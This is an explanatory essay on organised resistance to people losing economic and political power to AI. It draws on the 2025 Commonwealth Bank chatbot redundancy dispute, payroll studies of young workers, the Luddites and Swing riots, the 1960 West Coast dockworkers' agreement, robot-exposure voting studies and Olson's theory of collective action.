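# Organised responses to the loss of economic and political power to AI

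## What losing economic and political standing to AI means

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of people's influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence replaces them in running these systems. Workers, residents and citizens have begun to organise against it through strikes, union contracts, boycotts, street protest and local campaigns against data centres. They draw on a tradition of resistance to machines going back at least to the English machine-breakers of 1811. Their chances of success depend largely on leverage, the ability to win concessions by withholding or disrupting something the other side needs.

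A dispute at Australia's largest bank shows the difference between losing a job and losing leverage. Kathryn Sullivan had worked at Commonwealth Bank for 25 years and had spent the last few writing scripts and testing responses for Bumblebee, a customer-service chatbot. She expected the bank to find her another post when that work ended. Instead, it made her and 44 colleagues redundant in late July 2025, as the Australian broadcaster SBS's *Kathryn lost her banking job to a chatbot* recounts. The bank said a new AI voice bot had reduced the number of calls. But staff told their union that calls were rising, managers were offering overtime and team leaders were answering phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*.

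The union brought a case before the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and within weeks the bank withdrew the cuts. In a statement carried in The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, the bank said staff could keep their roles, move elsewhere in the bank or leave. Sullivan left. At the annual shareholders' meeting on 15 October 2025, she told the executives that some of the jobs on offer differed from those the bank had cut. The chairman, Paul O'Malley, replied, "We made a mistake." Michael West Media's *Worker who lost job to chatbot confronts bank bosses* (2025) also covered the meeting.

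On the union's account, the 45 had leverage because the bank still needed people to answer its phones. Their union and the tribunal turned that need into a concession, meaning something an employer or government grants under pressure that it would not otherwise have granted. Had the voice bot performed as the bank claimed, the same union could have filed the same dispute with far less behind it. (The bank has never confirmed the union's version in detail. O'Malley admitted only to overlooking some business considerations.)

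The cuts continued after the reversal. In May 2026 the chief executive, Matt Comyn, wrote that smaller teams would do some of the bank's work and that pretending otherwise protected nobody, according to The Straits Times' *Top Australia bank CEO says AI will mean smaller teams*. Around the start of July the bank announced plans to cut 176 technology jobs and about 100 others. The union accused it of advertising similar roles in India, according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank cuts more tech jobs*. The bank denied this and has also denied that AI directly caused its technology cuts of recent years. Competition from lower-paid workers abroad was weakening the position of Australian bank staff before chatbots began to do so.

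Other people keep their work but have little leverage over its terms. PEN America, a writers' organisation, interviewed 17 literary translators and 20 editors between January 2025 and February 2026. It found that most translators are underpaid freelancers without collective bargaining, and that the use of AI as a translation tool is spreading quickly (Publishers Weekly, *PEN America Finds Literary Translators Underpaid, Underappreciated*). Without collective bargaining, translators who object to a publisher's use of AI mostly have to do so individually.

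### Standing, influence and disempowerment

Economic standing consists of what people earn, how well they can bargain over it and what they own. Ownership matters because a person with shares or a pension fund can draw income from an automated firm that pays few wages. Political standing includes the vote and, less visibly, the government's need for citizens to pay taxes, do the work that keeps the country and its administration going, and serve in the army and police.

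*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways in which people keep institutions roughly in line with their wishes. They exert explicit influence deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting a company or refusing to work in an industry they dislike. They exert implicit influence without deciding to. Farmers, hauliers and baristas supply coffee because they earn a living from it, and their customers can buy it because they also do useful work. Governments have built schools and widened political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that implicit influence may well matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

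The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, a government funded mainly by oil or similar income that depends less on taxing its population. Such governments can buy the loyalty of elites and the military, and tend to be less accountable to everyone else. The comparison is imperfect because an oil state still needs human police, soldiers and clerks, any of whom may refuse an order. No known state has automated those jobs as well, but one that did would depend on its citizens even less than rentier states have.

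The two kinds of influence overlap in practice. A strike is an explicit act, but it hurts an employer only to the extent that the employer needs the strikers. If that need disappears, workers still have the legal right to strike, but it gives them little power. Voting is less vulnerable to this problem, because a vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. Kulveit and colleagues worry instead that elections could continue while politicians rely on AI systems for advice, drafting and even knowing what the law is, and while the state has less and less to lose by ignoring voters.

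They also distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people remain well off, perhaps better off than today, but their share of influence shrinks. Wages fall towards zero as a share of the economy, and people live on investments, redistribution or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). Public services may run well and crime may fall, but citizens can no longer change much. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that still counts as rich, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Politically, the state treats its population as a threat or a nuisance to manage. Relative disempowerment is milder but probably harder to organise against, since growth can hide it from the people it affects.

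### Who can withhold what

Leverage takes several forms, and different people hold each of them.

| What people can withhold | Who holds it | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Employees, above all when a union can call them out together | Software, or cheaper workers elsewhere, that can do the job |
| Custom | Consumers | Falling household income; firms that sell mainly to other firms |
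| Capital | Shareholders and pension savers | Small, scattered holdings |
| Votes | Citizens | Officials who depend on AI systems that voters cannot question |
| Taxes | Taxpayers | Public revenue that comes from AI profits instead of wages |
| Service and compliance | Soldiers, police, officials, and citizens who obey the law without coercion | Automated surveillance, weapons and administration |
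| Data and know-how | Writers, artists, users, and workers who train AI systems | A developer that already has what it needs |
| Consent to build | Residents near a proposed site and their local councils | Other sites, or a higher authority that overrules them |

Data differs from the rest because people can usually withhold it only once. In an account on the Finance Sector Union's website, Sullivan says she was excited while building the chatbot, which she thought would spare her the menial parts of her job. By the time she had reason to withhold her knowledge of how to handle customers, the bank already had it in writing.

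Hardly any of these is much use to a person acting alone. They require collective action, in which many people work towards a goal that none of them could reach alone, and each is tempted to leave the work to the others. Contestation from below is collective action to challenge AI by workers, residents, users or citizens who neither hold office nor run the companies. Top-down governance consists of the laws, regulators, treaties and company policies that people with formal authority establish. A single dispute often involves both. Commonwealth Bank's staff, for example, put pressure on the bank through a tribunal that Parliament had created.

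Economists disagree about how much technology contributes to workers' weak leverage. Bivens and Zipperer (2024), in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, blame employers' power and the policies that increased it, such as weak protection for unions and long periods of high unemployment. They write for the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours stronger unions. One of their examples is the "black box" in long-haul lorries, which companies first installed to check that drivers took their mandatory rest. Many companies now value it because it lets them pay drivers only for time spent moving cargo. The same record could show how many unpaid hours drivers spend queuing at ports. Bivens and Zipperer suspect that the much stronger Teamsters union of the 1950s would have kept the box out if employers had tried to impose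 it. They also point to the late 1990s, when the internet spread, productivity jumped and most workers' wages grew at a healthy rate because unemployment was very low.

If Bivens and Zipperer are right, workers can recover their leverage through organisation and policy, whatever AI does. But the black box could only monitor lorry drivers, not replace them, and a union can bargain over such a device for as long as the company needs drivers. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose their bargaining power once employers can use AI instead of workers. Workers' leverage may therefore depend largely on whether AI mainly assists and supervises people at work or takes their place. Bivens and Zipperer accepted that AI might be the technology that finally harms most workers, though they saw no evidence of it in March 2024.

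### How far the loss has gone by late 2026

The most closely watched evidence since then comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from the payroll company ADP to follow 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of their work a language model could do and divided them into five groups. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three. This shortfall was 15% in the data to July 2025.

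Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, so the study finds no sign of widespread job loss. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and employment is flat or rising where they use it mostly as an aid.

Workers' leverage depends as much on how the gap arose as on its size. Firms have mainly hired fewer young people. Dismissals have played a smaller part, and firms have not adjusted base pay. Sullivan and her colleagues could contest their redundancies because they had an employer, a union and a job to defend. A graduate whom no firm has hired has no employer to strike against or take to a tribunal.

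Whether AI caused the gap is in dispute, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that it did. The gap shrinks when they account for education. Some of it predates ChatGPT, and it is larger in the ADP data, which over-represent bigger firms, than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the same results, declines to treat any single study as definitive.

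The main rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring is remote work. People can often do AI-exposed jobs from home, so a study that measures the effect of one may pick up the effect of the other. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) examined 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they estimated the two effects together, the link between remote work and the fall in junior hiring remained, while the link with AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero. The Harvard economist David Deming notes in his Forked Lightning newsletter post *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release.

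That is a serious problem for the idea that AI started the decline, but less of a problem for the idea that AI has since deepened it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find the gap after controlling for remote work, and the gap kept widening in the first half of 2026, after Lambert and Schindler's data end. Deming's title allows for both causes, since he thinks remote work split junior jobs into routine tasks that a machine could later take over.

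Unemployment among young graduates has risen, and several analysts doubt that AI is the reason. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that AI did not explain the increase and that firms were less willing to hire new graduates into roles that people can do remotely, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026). The Economic Policy Institute observes in *Class of 2026* that unemployment also rose among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed occupations. A working paper by Temple University economist Joshua Mask found no consistent harm from AI exposure, according to the university's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026). Iscenko and Millet (2026) had already argued that the diagnosis in an earlier version of the payroll study was flawed. However, a briefing from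 SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, cites further studies that find reduced hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain. The evidence so far is compatible with a real effect of AI on one age group in some occupations, but it does not support claims of mass displacement.

Adoption figures offer a little evidence about when AI could have begun to affect employment. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* points out that only 3.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau in September 2023 that they used AI. Recent graduates had been losing ground to other workers well before then. In surveys from 2024 and 2025 that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, close to half of workers said they used AI. The figures for firms and workers are hard to compare, because an employee can use a chatbot that the employer never bought.

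A broader measure is the labour share, the part of national output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. In the United States it was 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, then the lowest since the official series began in 1947, according to Fortune (2026). GDN Online reported that it had fallen to 52.9% by the second quarter of 2026. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) treats the figure as a sign of how bargaining power is divided between labour and capital. However, the decline began decades ago, and weaker unions and globalisation caused much of it.

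A fall in workers' share of output while employment grows resembles the early stage of relative disempowerment. The same pattern would appear if income were moving from workers to shareholders, who are also people. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want statisticians to measure AI's share of output separately from the shares of labour and capital.

By these measures, most people in late 2026 still have most of the economic leverage they had in 2022, but many expect to lose it, and that expectation can itself move them to act. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for showing societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He points out that people respond to what they believe is coming as well as to what has already happened, as in a bank run, where customers who expect a failure cause it by withdrawing their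 money. Fear of AI could likewise bring workers and voters together while employers and governments still need them. If they wait for proof in the employment figures, they may have less leverage by the time they act. It is unclear whether AI weakens people's leverage faster than it gives them reason to use it.

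## Resistance to machines before AI, 1811 to 2022

The framework knitters of Nottinghamshire began breaking machines in 1811, while their employers still needed them. They made stockings on hand-operated knitting frames, mostly in their own homes. According to The Victorian Web, a knitter usually rented his frame from a master, who supplied the thread and sold the finished goods. By 1811, Britain's wartime restrictions on trade with Napoleonic France had cut off foreign markets, and a change in fashion had lowered the value of the knitters' work. According to a history from Murray State University, lost markets and high food prices threatened textile workers more than machinery did, but machinery was the easiest target to reach.

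In 1811 knitters from the surrounding villages gathered in Nottingham to tell employers about their hardships and frighten reluctant ones into paying more. The mayor and magistrates expected trouble, called out the civil power and kept a troop of cavalry ready, according to a report from the time in English Local History's *Frame breaking in Nottingham 1811* (2026). The knitters could not lawfully press their case as a union, because Parliament had banned trade unions and collective bargaining in 1799. Macmillan's textbook chapter *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking* lists aims that went well beyond machines, including minimum wages and an end to the flooding of the trade with workers who had served no apprenticeship.

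They also claimed to be upholding the rules of their trade. In a declaration reproduced in Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and the Combination Acts*, the knitters said an Act of Parliament was void because its sponsors had obtained it by deceit. They said their old charter was still in force and vowed to destroy every frame that made certain "spurious articles", shoddy goods they blamed for ruining the trade.

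The Luddites could not meet openly, so they depended on secrecy. A note of 23 December 1811, in the name of their mythical leader Ned Ludd, threatened death to anyone who informed on frame-breakers and to any constable who made inquiries. Members swore oaths of silence, but they also sent petitions, held public protests and wrote to officials, as The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* describes. Because the frames stood in workers' homes, the raiders often had to break into another knitter's house. A poster in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* offers a £200 reward in connection with one such raid near Nottingham, in which masked men with pistols, hammers and clubs entered the home of the framework knitter George Ball.

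### Bargaining by riot

The most influential interpretation of these attacks comes from the Marxist historian Eric Hobsbawm. In *The machine breakers* (1952), he argued that much machine-breaking was "collective bargaining by riot", in which workers destroyed machines, old or new, to make an employer concede on wages or conditions. They would just as readily burn his hayricks or cut the cloth on his looms if that hurt him more. Hobsbawm was rebutting the view that the Luddites were lashing out blindly at progress.

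A letter that Nottingham's town clerk wrote in 1814 shows why knitters might break knitting frames rather than strike. Knitters were then striking against J. and George Ray, a firm that employed mainly men who owned their frames. Such a firm was vulnerable to a strike because it had no way to replace the strikers and their frames. Most firms rented frames to their knitters, which gave them control over the men. The clerk thought breaking the frames was probably the most effective weapon against those firms. A master could presumably give a striker's frame to another knitter unless it was broken.

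Wrecking also helped workers keep a strike going. Badly paid strikers without a strike fund each had a reason to go back early, but if somebody had smashed a coal mine's winding gear, nobody could go back until the owner repaired it. Hobsbawm lists several successes from the century before the Luddites. West Country weavers who broke into masters' houses and spoiled their wool in 1726 and 1727 won something like a collective contract. Northumberland miners who burned pit-head machinery in the 1740s won a sizeable wage rise, and miners who rioted in 1765 won the freedom to choose their employer when their annual contracts ended.

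Some workers did object to machines that would take their jobs, but Hobsbawm argues that even they were selective about which machines they opposed. The Lancashire machine-breakers of 1778 to 1780 spared spinning jennies with 24 spindles or fewer, which a family could use at home, and destroyed the larger ones that suited only factories. Printers accepted power presses after 1815 with little fuss but fought later typesetting machines that threatened to downgrade them.

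He also noticed that employers tended to install machines when trade was good and other jobs were easy to find, so opposition was weak. By the time a slump came, employers had recruited new workers to run the machines, and the earlier workers could still attack the machines but could no longer stop production by walking out. The shearmen, skilled workers who finished woollen cloth, resisted for longer because they kept much of their control over the labour market even after partial mechanisation.

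Hobsbawm claims that the East Midlands movement of 1811 and 1812 did not oppose new machinery at all. The National Archives, by contrast, describe the Luddites as protesting against employers who used new machines to replace skilled workers and drive down pay. Regional differences explain part of the disagreement. Nottinghamshire knitters fought mainly over how employers used a familiar machine, whereas Yorkshire shearmen faced machines that did their job.

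The government treated Luddism as insurrection. Between March 1811 and February 1812 the Luddites smashed about 1,000 machines, worth £6,000 to £10,000 in total, by the Victorian Web's count; Knitting Together's *Luddite frame breaking* puts the number at over 800. The government sent about 12,000 troops to the disturbed districts, more than Wellington took to Portugal and Spain in 1808. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. In January 1813 a special court at York had 17 men hanged and others transported to the colonies. The main wave had ended by then, which EBSCO attributes partly to repression and partly to a better economy. Informers remained scarce, and Hobsbawm reports that nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a single Luddite, although many small masters must have known who had broken their frames.

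### The threshing machine

Farm labourers had a simpler reason to oppose the threshing machine, because it plainly took their work. They threshed by hand through the winter, using a flail to separate grain from the husk, and this supplied up to half of their income in those months. A horse-powered machine multiplied each worker's output by about five, and a water-powered one by about ten. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to attack the machines. The unrest spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities. Threatening letters to farmers and parsons were signed "Captain Swing", a mythical figure like Ned Ludd.

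Historians had long listed causes besides machinery, including a poor harvest, strained poor relief and the enclosure of common land where labourers had grazed a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tried to isolate the effect of threshing machines. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for advertisements that mentioned the machines, added those recorded in agricultural surveys, and matched the results to riots in 9,674 parishes. The probability of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% in those with at least one.

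That comparison could understate the effect of machines if farmers avoided buying them where they feared trouble, or overstate it if some unrecorded feature of a parish encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for a reason to own a machine that was unrelated to labourers' anger, and chose soil type. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers tended to grow less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with none. They also had fewer riots from 1830 to 1832, although heavy soil had not been related to unrest in earlier decades.

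By this method, each additional machine led to between 6.4 and 6.6 more riots, compared with an average of 0.3 riots per parish. The finding that machines increased riots is more credible than the size of the estimate. Newspapers and surveys missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, only 36 of which had advertised one. If each recorded machine stands for several unrecorded ones, the effect of a single machine must be smaller, perhaps nearer one riot than six. The method also assumes that wheat-growing land led to riots only by attracting machines. Caprettini and Voth support this by showing that heavy-soil parishes resembled the others in population density, occupations, poor relief and earlier unrest.

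The association between machines and riots was weaker where labourers had other ways to make a living. In the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town, it was only a third as strong as in the more distant half. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land. Caprettini and Voth call these comparisons suggestive, because they could not apply the soil method to the smaller samples. The pattern nevertheless fits the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit" (leaving) and "voice" (protesting), since labourers who could walk to a job in a mill town had less reason to riot.

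The riots spread from village to village along the main roads as labourers heard what their neighbours had done, without a union to organise them. They were more common in densely populated parishes. Places that had sent more men to the Napoleonic Wars also saw more unrest, so former soldiers may have helped. In the second half of 1830 alone, rioters attacked 514 threshing machines. Troops put down the rising, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which the government commuted.

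### What the rioters won

The labourers probably delayed machines more successfully than the Luddites did. Hobsbawm thinks they destroyed most of the threshing machines in the areas where they rose up. They had help from farmers and magistrates, who should have opposed them. A magistrates' clerk in Wiltshire reported that farmers were leaving their machines outside for the crowd to destroy, and many magistrates advised farmers to stop using them. Lord Melbourne, the home secretary, had to remind the magistrates that machines deserved the same legal protection as any other property.

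It is less certain how long the delay lasted. An earlier working paper by Caprettini and Voth, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in areas where the riots had occurred. The version published in 2020 omits this claim, which is therefore less well supported than the link between machines and riots. In Nottinghamshire, delay was not obviously the aim, and employers could respond by moving. According to the University of Nottingham, John Heathcoat moved production to Devon after Luddites broke 54 machines at his Loughborough lace factory in 1816.

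There is less evidence that machine-breaking protected wages. Sweeting, in *Digital Resistance Against the Lasting Manipulation of Capitalism*, credits the Luddites with helping to bring about living wages, drawing employers into negotiation and slowing the spread of new frames during a depression. He relies on a sympathetic history by the journalist Brian Merchant and opposes the large technology companies. The recovery of trade may have contributed as much as the Luddites did to any improvement in pay after 1812. The gang that attacked Heathcoat's factory seems to have formed after a wage cut, which suggests that earlier gains were insecure. Jedlička, who treats both movements as precedents for resistance to AI, concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived.

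The farm labourers' largest measurable effect was on parliamentary reform, which they had not asked for. In 1830 at most 3% of the English population could vote, and almost none of the growing industrial cities had their own members of Parliament. The Whigs, who formed a government that November, wanted to give seats to the cities and votes to more property owners, and the Tories opposed them. A reform bill passed the Commons by a single vote in March 1831, and the general election that followed was in effect a referendum on it.

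Most of the riots took place between the previous election and that one. *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015) used this timing to test whether the violence changed votes. Aidt and Franck counted how many of 2,818 riots occurred within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies, and compared that count with the share of its seats that Whigs and their Radical allies won in 1831. They allowed for each constituency's earlier support for the Whigs and for reform, its economy and the influence of local patrons.

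Each additional riot nearby was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the share of seats won by reformers. Across England, that share rose from 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6% in 1831. Aidt and Franck estimate that the riots alone would have raised it to 48.1%, which they describe as about half of the increase. By their own figures, it is 5.2 points out of 13.7, or closer to two-fifths. Other methods gave estimates two to five times as large. One used the walking time to Sevenoaks in Kent, where the unrest began, to predict the number of riots, reasoning that riots spread along the roads regardless of local politics.

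Two checks make coincidence less likely. The riots were not correlated with how constituencies had voted in 1830, before most of the riots took place, and riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no clear effect. Voters seem to have reacted to riots they saw rather than to news of riots elsewhere. They may have hoped that limited reform would keep the rural poor from joining radicals in the towns, which fits the theory that elites extend rights when they fear a revolt. Charles Grey, the Whig prime minister, described his principle as "reforming to preserve, and not to overthrow".

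*What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, a later study by the same economists, Aidt and Franck, examined how members of Parliament voted on the bill in March 1831. It found that rural violence near a member's constituency had no detectable influence on his vote. Urban violence had some influence, but petitions, peaceful public meetings and self-interest, such as the prospect of new seats in a member's county, mattered more. This is compatible with the earlier result, because most members did not live in the places that elected them and may have seen little of the burning ricks that alarmed their voters.

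The Reform Act of 1832 raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%. In the towns it gave the vote to men who occupied property worth £10 a year, and in the countryside to better-off tenant farmers. Riots by labourers had helped to frighten one propertied group into sharing power with another, but the rioters got nothing from the Act, and most of them did not get the vote until 1884.

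### The cost of delay

Many economists would count any success in delaying machines as a loss to later generations. If one worker with a machine can thresh as much grain as five without it, the other four can eventually make something else, and everyone's descendants are richer. Robert Allen's *Engels' Pause* (2009) gives figures that support this view but also show that wages lagged behind output for decades. British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Carl Benedikt Frey's *The Technology Trap* (2019) argues that Britain industrialised first partly because its rulers sided with inventors against the machine-breakers, which earlier governments often had not done.

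The first 60 years Allen describes were longer than most working lives. A knitter in 1811 could have accepted everything the economists say about 1900 and still had good reason to object to machines that would harm him and benefit strangers. David Ricardo, the leading economist of the time, came to agree that workers' hostility to machinery could be well founded.

The effect of workers' resistance also depends on what it delays. Later generations lose little if a threshing machine arrives ten years late and then spreads as it would have anyway, but they lose much more if the threat of riots discourages people from inventing the next machine. That is why the slower patenting reported in Caprettini and Voth's working paper would matter if the finding held up. Delay also gives older workers time to retire and younger ones time to choose another trade, a benefit not counted in output figures.

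A society could in principle adopt a machine and still reach a fair outcome if those who gained from it compensated those who lost. Dockworkers on the American West Coast in 1960 had someone to negotiate such a payment and a way to enforce it, which farm labourers in 1830 had lacked.

### The dockworkers' bargain of 1960

In the 1950s longshoremen still loaded most general cargo by hand. On the Pacific coast they belonged to the International Longshore and Warehouse Union, led by Harry Bridges. Since a strike in 1934 the union had shared control of the hiring halls that assigned men to ships, and it could close every port from San Diego to the Canadian border at once. It had used that power to win rules that preserved work. Employers had to hire gangs of a minimum size, often larger than the job required, and could not lift more than 2,100 pounds in a standard sling load. In some cases longshoremen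 unpacked a pallet that had arrived by lorry and restacked the goods by hand.

These rules slowed change, but employers kept finding ways round them. By 1957 Bridges and his colleagues were asking members whether to go on resisting port by port or to sell the rules while employers would still pay for them. Under an interim agreement in 1959, employers paid $1.5 million for a year's freedom to introduce new methods. In October 1960 the union signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement with the Pacific Maritime Association, which represented the shipping and stevedoring companies.

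Employers gained the right to bring in machinery, increase sling loads and cut gangs to the number of men the work needed. In return they promised to lay off no fully registered longshoreman because of the changes, and to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years. With the $1.5 million from 1959, the total came to $29 million. Part of it guaranteed registered men 35 hours' pay a week if mechanisation reduced their work. The rest paid for retirement. A man who retired at 65 after 25 years' service received $7,920 on top of his pension, or he could leave at 62 and draw the same amount in monthly payments of $220 until he was 65.

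The union had thus given up its power to obstruct in return for a share of the savings, and jobs were lost through retirement rather than dismissal. Trade grew so fast in the 1960s, helped by military cargo for Vietnam, that the pay guarantee was hardly needed. When the parties renewed the agreement in 1966, they ended the guarantee and divided the unspent money among the eligible men, who each received about $1,200.

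Employers still did better than the men. Paul Hartman's *Collective Bargaining and Productivity* (1969) found that they saved far more in labour costs than they paid into the fund. Many of the early savings came from heavier loads and smaller gangs, so some longshoremen worked harder instead of having a machine do the lifting. The union had set its price before anyone knew how completely the shipping container would transform the trade. In 1971 its members went on strike for a total of 134 days over who would pack and unpack containers, and over employers' right to hire steady crews outside the hiring hall's daily rotation.

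The agreement hurt people who had no say in it. The fund covered fully registered longshoremen, known as A men. B men, who had partial registration and took the work that A men left, could not draw on it and had no vote in the union. Casual labourers had even less protection. Young men who would once have found work on the docks no longer could, and no one represented them in the negotiations. Unions face the same difficulty with the fall in junior hiring in AI-exposed occupations since 2022, because they bargain for their present members.

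Few other groups of workers could have copied the longshoremen's deal. The longshoremen worked at ports that cargo could not easily bypass, they controlled much of the hiring, and their employers bargained as a single body. They have kept enough of that leverage to make automation a central issue in dock disputes since 2024. Workers in other industries were losing leverage, and the share of American employees who belonged to a union fell from about a third in the mid-1950s to about a tenth by 2022.

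### From the workplace to the ballot box

Industrial robots spread through American and European factories from the 1990s, mostly in carmaking, metals, plastics and electronics. They provoked nothing on the scale of the Swing riots. Several economists and political scientists have since looked for a reaction in election results.

Frey returned to the question with Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen in *Political Machinery* (2018), a study of the 2016 American presidential election. They compared local labour markets by their exposure to robots, estimated from the industries each area had specialised in and how quickly those industries had adopted them. An area that had long made cars, for example, counted as highly exposed. They also used the pace of adoption in European industries to predict exposure in the United States, which reduced the risk that some purely American development explained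 both robot adoption and votes.

Compared with the previous Republican candidate, Donald Trump gained more vote share in exposed areas, even after Frey and colleagues allowed for import competition, offshoring and the make-up of the population. They estimate that if exposure had not increased in the years just before the election, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency.

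A small effect would be enough to produce this result. Trump won those states by 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8 percentage points, so almost anything that moved one voter in a hundred could have decided them. The calculation also holds everything else constant, including how both candidates would have campaigned in a country with fewer robots. Because the data describe places, they cannot show which people changed their vote. They may have been machinists who lost their jobs, or shopkeepers who watched their town decline.

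Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, addressed this last weakness with surveys of individual voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A voter's current job could hide the effect of robots, since a welder displaced by one might now be driving a van. They therefore used characteristics such as age, sex, education and region to estimate the probability that each person would have held each occupation before robots spread. They combined those probabilities with the ease of automating each occupation and the speed of robot adoption in the person's country.

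People more exposed by this measure were more likely to support radical-right parties. They also reported more economic distress and dissatisfaction with politics. Comparisons between regions had concealed this pattern because automation creates winners and losers in the same town. The link with voting remained when Anelli and colleagues controlled for hostility to immigrants, cultural traditionalism, fear of losing status and exposure to globalisation.

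The estimate still depends on a prediction about each person's working life. That prediction is based on characteristics, above all education, that influence votes in many other ways, and no statistical control removes all of them. Some of the attitudes that Anelli and colleagues held constant may result from economic decline, so controlling for them could hide part of automation's effect. Neither study can establish that voters had robots in mind, because a person made worse off by a machine may blame a foreign factory or an immigrant.

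The politicians who benefited mostly encouraged that explanation. Trump promised tariffs and a border wall, and Europe's radical-right parties campaigned mainly against immigration and the European Union. None of them made the pace of automation a central issue, and the voters who turned to them gained no say over when factories installed more robots or who shared the savings.

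## Theories of when people act together, 1965 to 2001

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) rejected social scientists' long-held assumption that people with a shared interest will act on it together. He concluded that even if everyone in a large group is rational and agrees on a goal, they will usually do nothing to reach it unless somebody compels them or rewards them separately for helping. If the older assumption were right, factory workers who lost ground to robots should have built a movement to slow the machines or claim a share of the savings, but none of any size appeared. Later theorists tried to explain why people nevertheless act together. They disagree about how people would respond to a loss that comes slowly, falls unevenly and spreads over many occupations.

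### The free-rider problem

Suppose a campaign could win a law worth $2,000 to each of a million workers, or $2 billion in total. If one more helper raises the campaign's chance of success by one in a million, that helper's expected gain from helping is $2,000 divided by a million, or $0.002. A $2 bus fare to a meeting is a thousand times that amount. A worker who stays at home still gets the $2,000 if the campaign succeeds, because the law covers everyone. Each worker is therefore tempted to leave the work to others, which is known as the free-rider problem.

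Olson treated any shared victory as a public good, meaning that once one member of a group has it, nobody can feasibly withhold it from the others. Economists already used the term for services such as defence and policing, and a higher wage across an industry has the same property.

Olson argued that workers in a large organisation need not fear that others will copy their refusal to contribute, because nobody notices one missing subscription. He also doubted that loyalty could secure enough contributions. Patriotism is probably the strongest loyalty of modern times, yet no major state in modern history has managed to support itself on voluntary contributions instead of taxes.

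In Olson's view, a large group can be moved to act by selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person helps. A union might offer legal advice worth $30 to members only, which is 15,000 times the $0.002 in the example. It might also make membership a condition of the job. Olson thought most unions could not survive without some compulsion of this kind. The West Coast longshoremen's hiring halls gave their union similar power over workers. Ned Ludd's death threats against informers were a cruder selective incentive.

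Small groups can often do without such devices. If the same law would cost five companies $400 million each, any one of them would gain by spending $50 million to defeat it, even if the other four paid nothing. Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member has enough at stake to pay for the whole effort. He expected the others to let that member carry most of the cost. If no member would pay for everything but each would notice who was shirking, the group may still organise, though it has to coordinate. A million workers are a "latent" group, in which nobody's absence makes a noticeable difference. The companies may therefore begin a countermobilisation (organised action by those whose interests a movement threatens) before the workers have mobilised.

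His evidence for the advantage of small groups is suggestive at best. In one large bank, the committees that took action had an average of 6.5 members and the others had 14. But the bank's secretary explained that the bank kept committees small when it wanted action and made them larger when it wanted opinions, so a committee's purpose may have determined its size. Shareholders are a better example, because those with tiny holdings in a large company seldom try to remove bad managers, though they have the legal power to.

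People who lose income to AI across hundreds of occupations would be an extreme case of a latent group. Olson's theory implies that compact trades with an established union will organise first and bargain mainly for themselves, while most of the others do nothing. A slow loss further weakens the incentive to act. If the $2,000 disappears at $100 a year, a campaign over this year's loss alone gives each helper an expected gain of $0.0001. Uneven timing also makes organising harder, a problem Park and Tegmark modelled in 2023.

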